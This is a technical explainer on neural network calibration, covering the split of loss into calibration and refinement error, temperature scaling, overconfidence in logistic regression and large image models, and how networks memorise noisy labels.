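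This calculation works for any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy is proper. So is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. Write f(X) for the network's output on a random input X, and let C be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive that same output. Then

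expected loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

For cross-entropy, e(C) is the entropy of those frequencies, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ Cₖ ln(Cₖ / fₖ), the extra loss from predicting f when the frequencies are C. The first term is the calibration error, which is not comparable to the ECE because it uses a different distance. The second term is the refinement error.

Statisticians knew this split long before deep learning. Berta and colleagues added a second way to define the two parts. They proved that the refinement error is the lowest loss anyone can reach by relabelling the outputs:

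refinement error = min over g of the expected loss of g(f(X))

Here g is any fixed function that maps one set of probabilities to another, and the best g replaces each output with the frequencies C. Because g depends only on the network's output, it cannot separate two inputs that receive the same output. The calibration error is the amount by which the best g reduces the loss.

| | Correct | Confidence | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
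|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Later | 92% | 0.999 | 0.554 | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| Later, after relabelling | 92% | 0.92 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 |

Refinement error is related to test error but contains more information. Suppose another network is also right on 92% of examples, but its confidence is 0.99 on half of all examples and 0.85 on the other half, and its accuracy on each half equals its confidence. Its test error is still 8%, but its refinement error is only 0.239 because its confidence partly indicates which predictions are doubtful.

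Searching through every possible relabelling would overfit a finite validation set, so Berta and colleagues fit a single temperature and use the loss after temperature scaling as their estimate of the refinement error. They tracked calibration and refinement error while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first and refinement error later, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch where neither was at its minimum. They left out weight decay to exaggerate the effect, so this run illustrates the pattern clearly but is a poor guide to its usual size.

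The temperature has to be fitted on data outside the training set. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, found the same gap between training and test ECE as Carrell and colleagues. They point out that a calibration penalty computed on the same training data would help little, since the network already looks well calibrated there, so they computed it on a tenth of the training data that they had set aside.

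### The two-class Gaussian model

Berta and colleagues also describe a simple case in which the size and direction of the weights have entirely separate effects. Two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common. Their inputs follow Gaussian distributions in several dimensions, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier computes the score w·x and gives class +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so the score is the classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability it gives class +1 divided by the probability it gives class −1.

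Within each class the scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation

s = √(wᵀΣw)

Berta and colleagues call this the confidence level, because larger scores give probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The average score is w·μ in one class and −w·μ in the other. The distance between these averages, measured in standard deviations, is what they call the expertise of the classifier:

a = 2 w·μ / s

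The classifier gets an input from class +1 wrong when its score falls below zero, which is a/2 standard deviations under the class average. The error rate is therefore

error = Φ(−a/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If we multiply all the weights by three, both w·μ and s triple, so the expertise and the error stay the same. They depend only on how well the direction of w lines up with the best possible direction.

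Calibration also depends on the size of the weights. Applying Bayes' rule to the two bell curves gives the true log-odds for inputs with a score of z:

true log-odds = (a/s) · z

The classifier's own log-odds are z. It is perfectly calibrated if its confidence level s equals its expertise a, and overconfident if s is larger than a. Multiplying the weights by a/s removes all of the calibration error without changing any predicted class. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of s/a.

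Suppose training raises the expertise from 2.5 to 2.8 but the confidence level from 2.5 to 8.4. Computing the expected loss numerically gives the same pattern as in the three-loss example.

| | Expertise | Confidence level | Error | Loss | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Later | 2.8 | 8.4 | 8.1% | 0.338 | 0.198 |

At the later point the classifier's log-odds are three times too large. When it gives a class a probability of 0.998, the true probability is 0.88.

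In this model, the refinement error depends only on the expertise and, like the error rate, falls as the expertise grows. Loss and error therefore always move in the same direction after the best rescaling, so any difference in direction must come from calibration. Higher accuracy did not require worse probabilities here, because a single division restores good ones.

The model is convenient partly because of its assumptions. If the classes are not equally common, the correction also needs a shift, and with more than two classes it may need a matrix. The logits of a real network also may not follow bell curves. Guo and colleagues' success with a single temperature suggests that the simple correction can still work well.

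The same paper also shows that test loss can fall while a classifier gets worse at separating the classes. Berta and colleagues analysed classifiers fitted to samples from this model with a penalty on large weights, and varied the strength of the penalty. Whether calibration error or refinement error reached its minimum first depended on the data. If most features were about equally informative, the calibration minimum usually came first, which matches what they saw in image networks. If a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, the refinement minimum came first. In that second case, the total loss can keep falling after refinement error has started to rise, because calibration error falls by more.

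### Language models trained on repeated text

Language models can also become more accurate while their loss rises. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion weights to predict each token from the ones before it, using 64 passes over only 1.5 billion different tokens. The validation loss eventually rose, the usual sign of overfitting, but results on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

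To score such a test, we compute the model's loss on each answer option and take the option with the lowest loss. The result depends on the differences between the losses, not on how high they are. Ni and colleagues found that once the model began to overfit, its average loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but more on the wrong ones. If the loss on a right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.3 to 3.1, the model assigns both a lower probability than before, but the gap in favor of the right answer grows from 0.3 to 0.6.

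This differs from what Mukhoti and colleagues saw in their image network, where the loss on correct predictions kept falling. Ni and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure made the model too confident about certain stretches of text. This is plausible, but the widening gap isn't enough to establish it. The validation loss and the test scores also come from different texts, so part of the disagreement may be unrelated to calibration. When Ni and colleagues trained models to write code, accuracy on the coding tests did eventually decline, typically some time after the validation loss had begun to rise.

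### When test error rises too

Rising loss is sometimes an accurate warning. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of linear classifier as Soudry and colleagues, but with partly random labels. Each input belongs to class +1 with some probability, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. The classifier can still fit every training label, including those from the less likely class, when there are at least as many independent features as training examples.

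They proved that if gradient descent runs forever in this setting, the expected loss on new data grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a fixed level. If it stops at a well-chosen time, the loss, calibration error and error rate all approach the best achievable values as the training set grows. The proof uses the true weights to choose that time, so this method can't be used in practice. For a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best error rate, while gradient descent stopped in time needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, loss and error on new data were both low at a suitable stopping point, and both rose once the classifier began to fit every label.

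The weights grow in the maximum-margin direction in both papers, but this improves predictions on only some data sets. Soudry and colleagues expected the error to improve "for many datasets", and their experiment used the standard CIFAR-10 labels, which are mostly correct.

Wu and colleagues also give an inequality that makes the relation between loss and error precise. In their setting,

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

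where "excess" means the amount above the best possible value. A loss within 0.005 of the best guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best. A loss far above the best guarantees nothing, since the error may be large or small. Low test loss is therefore good evidence of low test error, and high test loss is weak evidence of high test error.

With ordinary labels, clear cases of test loss and test error rising together are harder to find. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes a small one. The validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60% between epochs 6 and 9. Three epochs are too few to tell whether the drop would have lasted. In Soudry and colleagues' much longer run, the error also rose by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, but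 later fell to its lowest value.

The contrast is clearer in experiments that change only the labels. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, using either the original labels, a set by human annotators with about 17% mistakes, or a set with about 40%. With more mistakes, test loss and test error both turned upward more sharply, the loss more so than the error. With 40% wrong labels, test error was lowest at around epoch 5 and clearly higher by epoch 50, a loss of accuracy that temperature scaling could not have undone.

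Ranjan and colleagues also refitted the temperature after every epoch. On the noisiest labels, the best temperature rose during training, which means the network became increasingly overconfident. After scaling, the loss curve lined up with the error curve, so a network could have low loss and low error at the same epoch.

Refitting the temperature in this way is a reasonable test of why the test loss is rising. If the loss after scaling keeps falling, the network is still getting better at separating the classes, and the rise comes from excess confidence that a single temperature can correct. If the scaled loss rises too, either the outputs separate the classes less well than before, or their calibration has worsened in a way that one temperature can't correct. Berta and colleagues use the scaled loss to choose when to stop training.

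For networks trained on mostly correct labels, the runs by Guo, Soudry and Mukhoti and their colleagues all fit the first explanation. A rising test loss in such a network is good evidence that it is growing too confident in its mistakes, but not, by itself, that it is making more mistakes. It is even weaker evidence of memorised labels, because a classifier trained on perfectly clean data would produce the same rise as long as it got some new examples wrong.

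### When decisions use the probabilities

Overconfidence does no harm if someone only needs the most likely class, but many applications also need a reliable confidence score. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the way. In medicine, a case should go to a doctor when the diagnostic network's confidence is low. Both uses require the network's confidence to be low when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

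The two networks from the three-loss example show what this can cost. Suppose a human review costs 1 unit and always finds the right answer, and an uncaught mistake costs 20 units. Review is then cheaper whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%.

The earlier network is right 90% of the time and has a confidence of 0.9, which implies a 10% chance of a mistake, so every case goes to review at a cost of 1. The later network is right 92% of the time, but its outputs imply only a 0.1% chance of a mistake, so no case goes to review. The 8% of predictions that are wrong cost 20 each, which makes the average cost 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 per case, 60% more than with the earlier network. After recalibration, the later network's outputs imply an 8% chance of a mistake, so every case goes to review and the cost returns to 1.

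If a mistake costs only 5 units, the threshold is 20% and neither network sends anything to review. The earlier network costs 0.5 units per case and the later one 0.4, so the later one is better even though its test loss is 70% higher. Overconfidence does harm here only when the threshold lies between the stated and true chances of a mistake. The harm from a given calibration error therefore depends on the costs, which neither the test loss nor the ECE includes.

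Recalibration cannot recover everything, either. Suppose the later network's 8% error rate is the average of 1% in one half of the cases and 15% in the other, but the network gives every case the same confidence. With recalibrated outputs, every case goes to review, at a cost of 1 each. A network that could tell the halves apart would send only the risky half to review, and the average cost would be 0.6. The difference of 0.4 results from grouping loss, the part of the refinement error that arises when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same output.

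Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and Koyejo (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, analyzed both effects for binary decisions. They derived a formula for the excess risk that miscalibration causes, and upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that remains after recalibration. Recalibration removes most of the excess risk in some situations, but in others grouping loss accounts for most of it and the network needs further training. They report that on language tasks these estimates could be used to identify when further training was worthwhile.

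A temperature also works only for data similar to the data used to fit it. Mukhoti and colleagues cite earlier findings that temperature scaling fails to calibrate a network when the inputs no longer resemble that data. An image classifier with a temperature fitted on photos from clear days could still be badly overconfident on photos taken in fog.

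## Overconfidence without memorisation, and large networks without overconfidence

Models too small to memorise their training data can still be poorly calibrated, and the largest networks are not always the most overconfident. We would expect neither if networks were overconfident because they are large enough to memorise their training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) still gives memorisation as the usual explanation.

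### A model too small to memorise

Bai and colleagues tested the first prediction on logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss, under conditions that should favour it. The inputs x follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and each label is 1 with probability

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w*·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and 0 otherwise. The classifier has exactly this form, so it only has to estimate the true weights w*. It has many more training examples, n, than weights, d, and no penalty on large weights.

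They proved that it is overconfident anyway. Their theorem covers the limit in which n and d grow together while the ratio d/n stays at a small fixed value. When the classifier gives class 1 a probability p above 0.5, the true frequency of that class is lower than p by about

Cₚ · d/n

where Cₚ is positive at every p between 0.5 and 1. The gap shrinks as the number of examples per weight grows, but its sign does not change.

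In simulations with 100 dimensions and true weights of length 1, the classifier was overconfident at every training-set size from 400 to 10,000, and the measured curves closely matched the theory. At p = 0.9, the leading term of the formula gives a Cₚ of about 1.34, so predictions of 0.9 come true about 83% of the time with 2,000 examples and about 89% with 10,000. Memorisation cannot be the cause, because the labels are so random that even the true weights predict only about two-thirds of them correctly, and a linear classifier with 100 weights has practically no chance of fitting all 2,000.

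The cause is estimation error, which makes the fitted weight vector ŵ too long and turns it away from w*. In the 99 directions at right angles to w*, the correct weight is zero. But in any finite sample, each of these directions correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and the classifier lowers its training loss by giving it a small weight. With 2,000 examples, a typical weight is about 0.05, but the vector of all 99 has length about 0.5. The component of ŵ along w* is also about 5% too long. To leading order in d/n, ŵ is therefore about a sixth longer than w* and points about 25 degrees away from it.

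Both errors appear in the formula for the true frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive a prediction of p:

E[σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z )]

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, σ⁻¹(p) is the classifier's log-odds, and the average is over a standard normal variable Z. Excess length and a wrong angle both shrink the first term, so the true log-odds are closer to zero than the classifier's. The second term is the part of w*·x that the classifier misses. It averages to zero, but σ flattens as it approaches one, so a positive value adds less probability than an equally large negative value removes.

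The flattening of σ matters because a different curve can produce underconfidence. Bai and colleagues replaced σ with other increasing functions, both in the data and in the classifier, and adjusted the loss to match. Any function that flattens throughout the range above 0.5 leads to overconfidence at every level. If the function steepens there, the averaging raises the true frequency, which can outweigh the effect of the long weights. They found that one such function, ½ + (z − sin z)/4π for z between −2π and 2π, produces underconfidence, but only for predictions between 0.5 and about 0.511. Every such function must eventually flatten because no probability can exceed one, so in this setting a classifier cannot be underconfident at every level.

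Real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression on five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each. The training loss stayed well above zero, yet the classifier was overconfident on test images. To rule out the possibility that this happened because a linear classifier is the wrong kind of model for photographs, they drew new random labels for all the images from the fitted classifier's probabilities and trained a second classifier on them. The second classifier was even more overconfident, although it had exactly the right form for the new labels.

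This is overfitting in a loose sense, because the weights follow chance features of the sample. But the resulting errors are small and spread over many weights, which need not retain any individual label. The probabilities are also easy to correct. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, studied Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the logits on held-out data. They proved that, for a curve very close to the logistic one, Platt scaling with enough held-out data gives the best probabilities that can be computed from the classifier's scores. How much it must shrink the scores depends on the angle θ.

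### Large networks that are not overconfident

The second prediction seemed well supported in 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) with 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.3 million training images.

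Three recent families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated: Vision Transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches; MLP-Mixer, which also works without convolutions (small filters that slide across the image); and BiT, a family of ResNets. All three had first trained on larger image collections (pretraining). Their largest members have between 590 and 937 million weights, compared with 62 million for AlexNet, a much older and worse calibrated network. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger network misclassified fewer images than the smaller one (11.8% compared with 19.4%) but had a higher ECE (0.017 compared with 0.010).

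As that pair suggests, larger networks in nearly every family were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. But size did not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than the BiT networks, and changing the size of a BiT network could not close the gap. The SimCLR networks are ResNets, like the BiT networks, and the smallest networks in the two families have almost the same number of weights. But the SimCLR networks were pretrained without labels, and they tended to be worse calibrated than BiT networks of the same accuracy.

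More pretraining data did not consistently improve calibration either. Minderer and colleagues pretrained two BiT networks on three datasets of very different sizes, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and measured their ECE after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | ECE with 26 million weights | ECE with 388 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
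| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Pretraining length had a clearer effect. For the larger of these two architectures, longer pretraining lowered the test error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

Differences in ECE of about 0.01 are sensitive to the number of bins, though. The number Minderer and colleagues used determined whether less accurate BiT networks had a higher or lower ECE than more accurate ones. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which inflates the estimate, especially for less accurate networks.

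*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from a general lack of confidence.

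Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, measured an even larger ECE of 0.262 for EVA02-Large, one of the most accurate ImageNet networks. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.030. They do not report the direction of the error, but most of it must be underconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed one, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the network's error rate, which is far below 26%.

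Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include architecture, pretraining, and training methods that limit confidence. Minderer and colleagues had already found one underconfident model family, the only one in their study trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the labelled class slightly below one.

The good calibration of non-convolutional networks may not carry over to other tasks. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks on four medical image collections, the convolutional ones were consistently better calibrated. On distorted skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it does in older networks. On ImageNet, however, the newer networks had become better calibrated under distortion, which Hekler and colleagues attribute to pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

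Size was an equally poor predictor of calibration in models that answer questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same family, and the larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in 7.

### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell and colleagues proposed a simpler way to organise such results. They split the calibration error on new data into two parts:

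test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This inequality always holds. The second part is the calibration generalisation gap. Carrell and colleagues then made two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that the training ECE is usually close to zero, even when the network still gets many training examples wrong. The second is a bound on the gap:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

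If both hold, the test ECE is at most about the difference between test and training error. They checked the bound on several convolutional and non-convolutional architectures, in the two-class car and truck task and in a ten-class version, and it held throughout training.

The first claim is plausible because cross-entropy is a proper loss, so if a classifier is miscalibrated on the training set, its training loss can still be lowered. In logistic regression, temperature scaling on the training data would change nothing once the training loss is minimised, but the same classifier is overconfident on new data.

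Average confidence helps explain the bound. Suppose a network misclassifies 4% of its training images and 10% of new images. If it is calibrated on the training set, its average confidence there is 0.96. If it is no more confident on new images, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy of 0.90 by at most 0.06, the difference between the two error rates. If it is also overconfident in every bin, its ECE on new images equals the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

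By the same reasoning, once a network makes no training errors, the bound implies only that its ECE is at most its test error, which is true of any overconfident network. The bound is informative earlier in training, or for networks that never fit all their labels.

Carrell and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the network the same size. They trained a small Vision Transformer for 100 passes over 10,000 car and truck images, and trained the same network for the same number of steps on a million images, each used only once. The test ECE was similar in both runs until about step 500, after which it climbed in the run with repeated images and went to zero in the run with fresh ones. They also trained eight networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and those with a higher final test error had a proportionally higher ECE.

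Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim holds universally, and Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) have since reported a counterexample to the first in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the training ECE started low, rose, and fell again only later. When they trained it with the Muon optimiser, the training ECE dropped almost to zero while the network became severely overconfident on test images. They explain that Muon produced unusually large margins on the training images, but a misclassified test image has a negative margin, which nothing in training directly corrects.

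The same pattern appears outside classification. In *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied networks that estimate the 3D position of every pixel in a photograph and output a confidence for each estimate. The typical error was 2.4 times as large as the confidence implied. To test whether too little training caused the overconfidence, they trained the part that outputs the confidence to the optimum of its loss on the training scenes, but it was still overconfident on new scenes.

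Theory supports the split between training calibration error and gap more firmly than it supports the bound. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) proves that a variant of calibration error on new data is at most its value on the training data plus a generalisation gap. The proof does not relate this gap to the difference in classification error between training and new data.

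### Why the number of weights predicts so little

Overconfidence follows the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data more closely than it follows the model's size. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can predict new images almost as well as its training images, while a linear classifier with 100 weights can do clearly worse on new examples. In Bai and colleagues' setting, the number of weights matters only relative to the number of examples, and every weight needs its own estimate from the training data. A deep network's weights are not independent in this way, because its architecture restricts what it learns easily and pretraining sets most of its weights before training on the task begins.

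Two differences between the studies may explain why Carrell and colleagues found a large benefit from more images while Minderer and colleagues found almost none across a 300-fold range. Carrell and colleagues varied the number of labelled images for the task itself, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied only the pretraining images and then trained every network on the same ImageNet training set. Minderer and colleagues' ECE values after temperature scaling also leave out most of the general overconfidence that Carrell and colleagues measured.

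The first claim does not apply to underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt if their training methods lower their confidence. A network trained on softened labels or heavily altered images no longer minimises the plain cross-entropy on its original training set, so it need not be calibrated on that set.

For networks trained with plain cross-entropy, measured overconfidence is thus a useful sign of a gap between training and test accuracy. If Carrell and colleagues' claims hold, a test ECE of 0.10 means that the network is at least about ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Test accuracy can still improve while overconfidence grows. In their car and truck run, the test error was falling when the test ECE began to climb. A low ECE is weaker evidence about the gap, because temperature scaling can lower the ECE without changing the accuracy on either set.

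## How a network becomes confident in wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels raises a network's accuracy on its training data without improving its accuracy on new data, so the gap between the two widens. Wrong labels also lower the confidence the network should have in its labels, and we can judge its growing confidence against that level.

### The confidence that noisy labels justify

Under uniform noise with ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the best forecast that does not rely on memorised labels gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class about 0.044. It has a loss of 0.51 on each correct label and 3.11 on each wrong one, so its average loss is

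0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 3.11 = 1.55

This is the noise floor, the lowest average loss that a network can reach without memorising individual labels. For N classes and a corruption rate of ρ, it equals

−(1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) − ρ ln ρ + ρ ln(N − 1)

With ten classes, the lowest expected training loss without memorising labels is 0.94 at ρ = 0.2, 1.55 at ρ = 0.4 and 1.99 at ρ = 0.6. With 60,000 examples and ρ = 0.4, random variation in the number of wrong labels typically changes the average loss of the best forecast by only about 0.005. If the training loss is well below 1.55, the network must therefore have memorised some of the labels.

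Unlike entropy, the training loss also distinguishes a network that has memorised every false label from one that confidently predicts the true classes instead. The first has a loss near zero, while the second has a loss of about 3.6 if it gives the true class a probability of 0.999 on every image. A loss above the floor does not rule out memorisation. If the second network memorised half of the false labels and kept giving the true class a probability of 0.999 on all other images, its loss would be about 1.8.

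### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

Networks can learn wrong labels quite easily. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained several standard networks without adjusting the training settings. One network with 1.6 million weights matched all the random labels and got 9.8% of the test images right, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also matched its whole training set, but got 86% of the test images right. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

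A network can fit its training set perfectly whether or not it has learned anything that applies to new images, but it reaches that fit differently in each case. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. When only some labels are wrong, the network first predicts the true class even for many of its mislabelled training images, and later switches to their false labels.

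The gradient of the cross-entropy loss helps explain this order. On the logit of the true class, the gradient is p − 1 if the label is correct and p if it is wrong, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. Training raises the logit when the gradient is negative. If 40% of the labels are wrong and p is the same for every image, the average gradient is p − 0.6, so training raises the logit on average while p is below 0.6.

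| Probability of the true class | Gradient from a correct label | Gradient from a wrong label | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

At first the correct labels dominate, because there are more of them and each has a larger gradient. When the predicted probability of the correct class reaches 0.6, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels cancel out. A network that treated all images of a class alike would stop there, at the noise floor. But each example still has a sizeable gradient, and no two images are identical, so the network can lower its loss further by using details that distinguish individual images to memorise their labels.

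Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) analysed the gradients during this process in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. As the network fits the correctly labelled examples, its outputs on them saturate and their gradients fade, while the gradients from mislabelled examples remain large. For example, if 40% of the labels are wrong and the true class has a probability of 0.95 on every image, the wrong labels together contribute more than twelve times as much gradient as the correct ones. They then dominate the updates, and the network starts to memorise them.

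The group proved that even a linear classifier goes through these phases. In their model, the inputs form two Gaussian clouds centred on v and −v, where v is a unit vector. The noise redraws each label at random with probability Δ, which makes about Δ/2 of the labels wrong. The theorem assumes small variance in each direction and slightly fewer dimensions than examples. At first, gradient descent moves the weights toward v, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes of the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, the gradients from correct labels shrink and those from wrong labels grow. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

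In the proof, all examples have gradients of similar size early in training, so their sum points roughly in the direction that the correctly labelled majority supports. Once the weights line up with that direction, the gradient turns toward directions perpendicular to it. A high-dimensional space has enough of these for the classifier to fit each wrong label separately.

Neither phase therefore requires a deep network. Liu and colleagues also saw both phases in a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and used the analysis to design a training penalty against memorisation. Their account makes Chen and colleagues' suspicion about early saturation more specific. As examples saturate, their gradients shrink, which removes most of what had kept the network from fitting wrong labels, though the saturated examples do not themselves push it to fit them.

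### What memorisation does to accuracy

Baygorrea and Gomes measured both phases in a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. It had two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights. They trained it on the 60,000 training images of MNIST for 200 epochs, using Adam with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Of the 89 main runs, 60 used uniform noise, ten at each of six corruption rates from 0 to 1. Another 20 used two other methods to replace all the labels. The last nine paired each of three sets of wrong labels with each of three sets of starting weights at ρ = 0.4.

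The table gives averages over ten runs with uniform noise. Test accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true class. Memorisation starts when the network predicts the false label for a tenth of its mislabelled training images.

| Corruption rate ρ | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when memorisation starts | Final test accuracy | 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% | 100% |
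| 0.2 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.5% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.4, the network's test accuracy peaked after only five epochs. At that point it predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images, and its predictions matched 59% of the training labels, about the same share as were correct. It had memorised half of the false labels by epoch 20, 90% by epoch 45 and 98% by the end. Test error rose from 3.5% to 34%, so the network overfitted in the standard sense.

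Confidence alone would have been a poor warning of overfitting. Around epoch 6 of the runs at ρ = 0.4, the average confidence on the training set was 0.61, almost exactly what the noise justifies. In the runs without wrong labels, it was already 0.96 after the first epoch, yet those networks classified 98.5% of the test images correctly at the end. The two cases differ in how far confidence rises above the level that the noise justifies, and we can calculate that level only if we know the corruption rate.

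The loss of accuracy did not depend on fitting the last few labels. None of the main runs with wrong labels interpolated. Baygorrea and Gomes did a further 280 runs, varying the data, the type of noise and the training method. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, every run with wrong labels interpolated. Averaged over corruption rates from 0.2 to 0.8, those networks ended 39.8 percentage points below their best accuracy, compared with 40.3 for Adam. A small amount of weight decay reduced the loss only to 39.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the loss was 35.7 points.

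### Why test errors mirror the training noise

The final accuracies are all close to 1 − ρ, which is far worse than the labels allow. The true class remains the most common label at every corruption rate below 0.9, so a classifier that always predicted the most common label for each kind of image would be right almost every time. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, propose that when networks fit their whole training set, their predictions on new images instead resemble random draws from the noisy labels, so the errors reappear in about the same proportions and on the same kinds of image.

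"Distributional Generalization: A New Kind of Generalization" describes an experiment in which the ten CIFAR-10 classes were relabelled as "animal" or "object". The label of 30% of the cats was then changed to "object", which made 3% of all the labels wrong. A large ResNet was trained until it fitted every label. On the test set, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and most other animals correctly, even though no training label identified an animal as a cat.

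Nakkiran and Bansal state this as a conjecture. Let L(x) be any way of sorting the inputs into groups that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. Then, with f(x) for the predicted class and y for the noisy label,

(L(x), f(x)) has nearly the same distribution as (L(x), y)

In each such group, the network predicts each class about as often as it appears among the labels. The condition on L matters, because when they repeated the cat experiment with a multilayer perceptron, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, the errors were no longer confined to cats.

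The conjecture has been proved for a much simpler learner, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If a test image shows a 3 and the most similar training image is also a 3, the copied label is wrong with probability ρ. The accuracy is therefore 1 − ρ, however many training examples there are. The proof further assumes only that the nearest neighbours of random test inputs are distributed like the test inputs.

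A vote among several neighbours removes part of the noise. Suppose that every neighbour belongs to the true class, and that ties are broken at random. A simple calculation for ten classes with uniform noise gives these accuracies, next to the ones that Baygorrea and Gomes measured:

| Corruption rate ρ | Copy one neighbour | Vote among three | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 92.4% | 85.5% |
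| 0.4 | 60% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 21.8% | 20.0% |

The trained network's result matches the first column or falls between the two at every corruption rate. The network behaved as if it mostly copied single labels, with a little averaging. A learner that took a vote among five neighbours would reach 88% accuracy at ρ = 0.4. It could store every training label and still ignore most of the wrong ones when it classifies new images.

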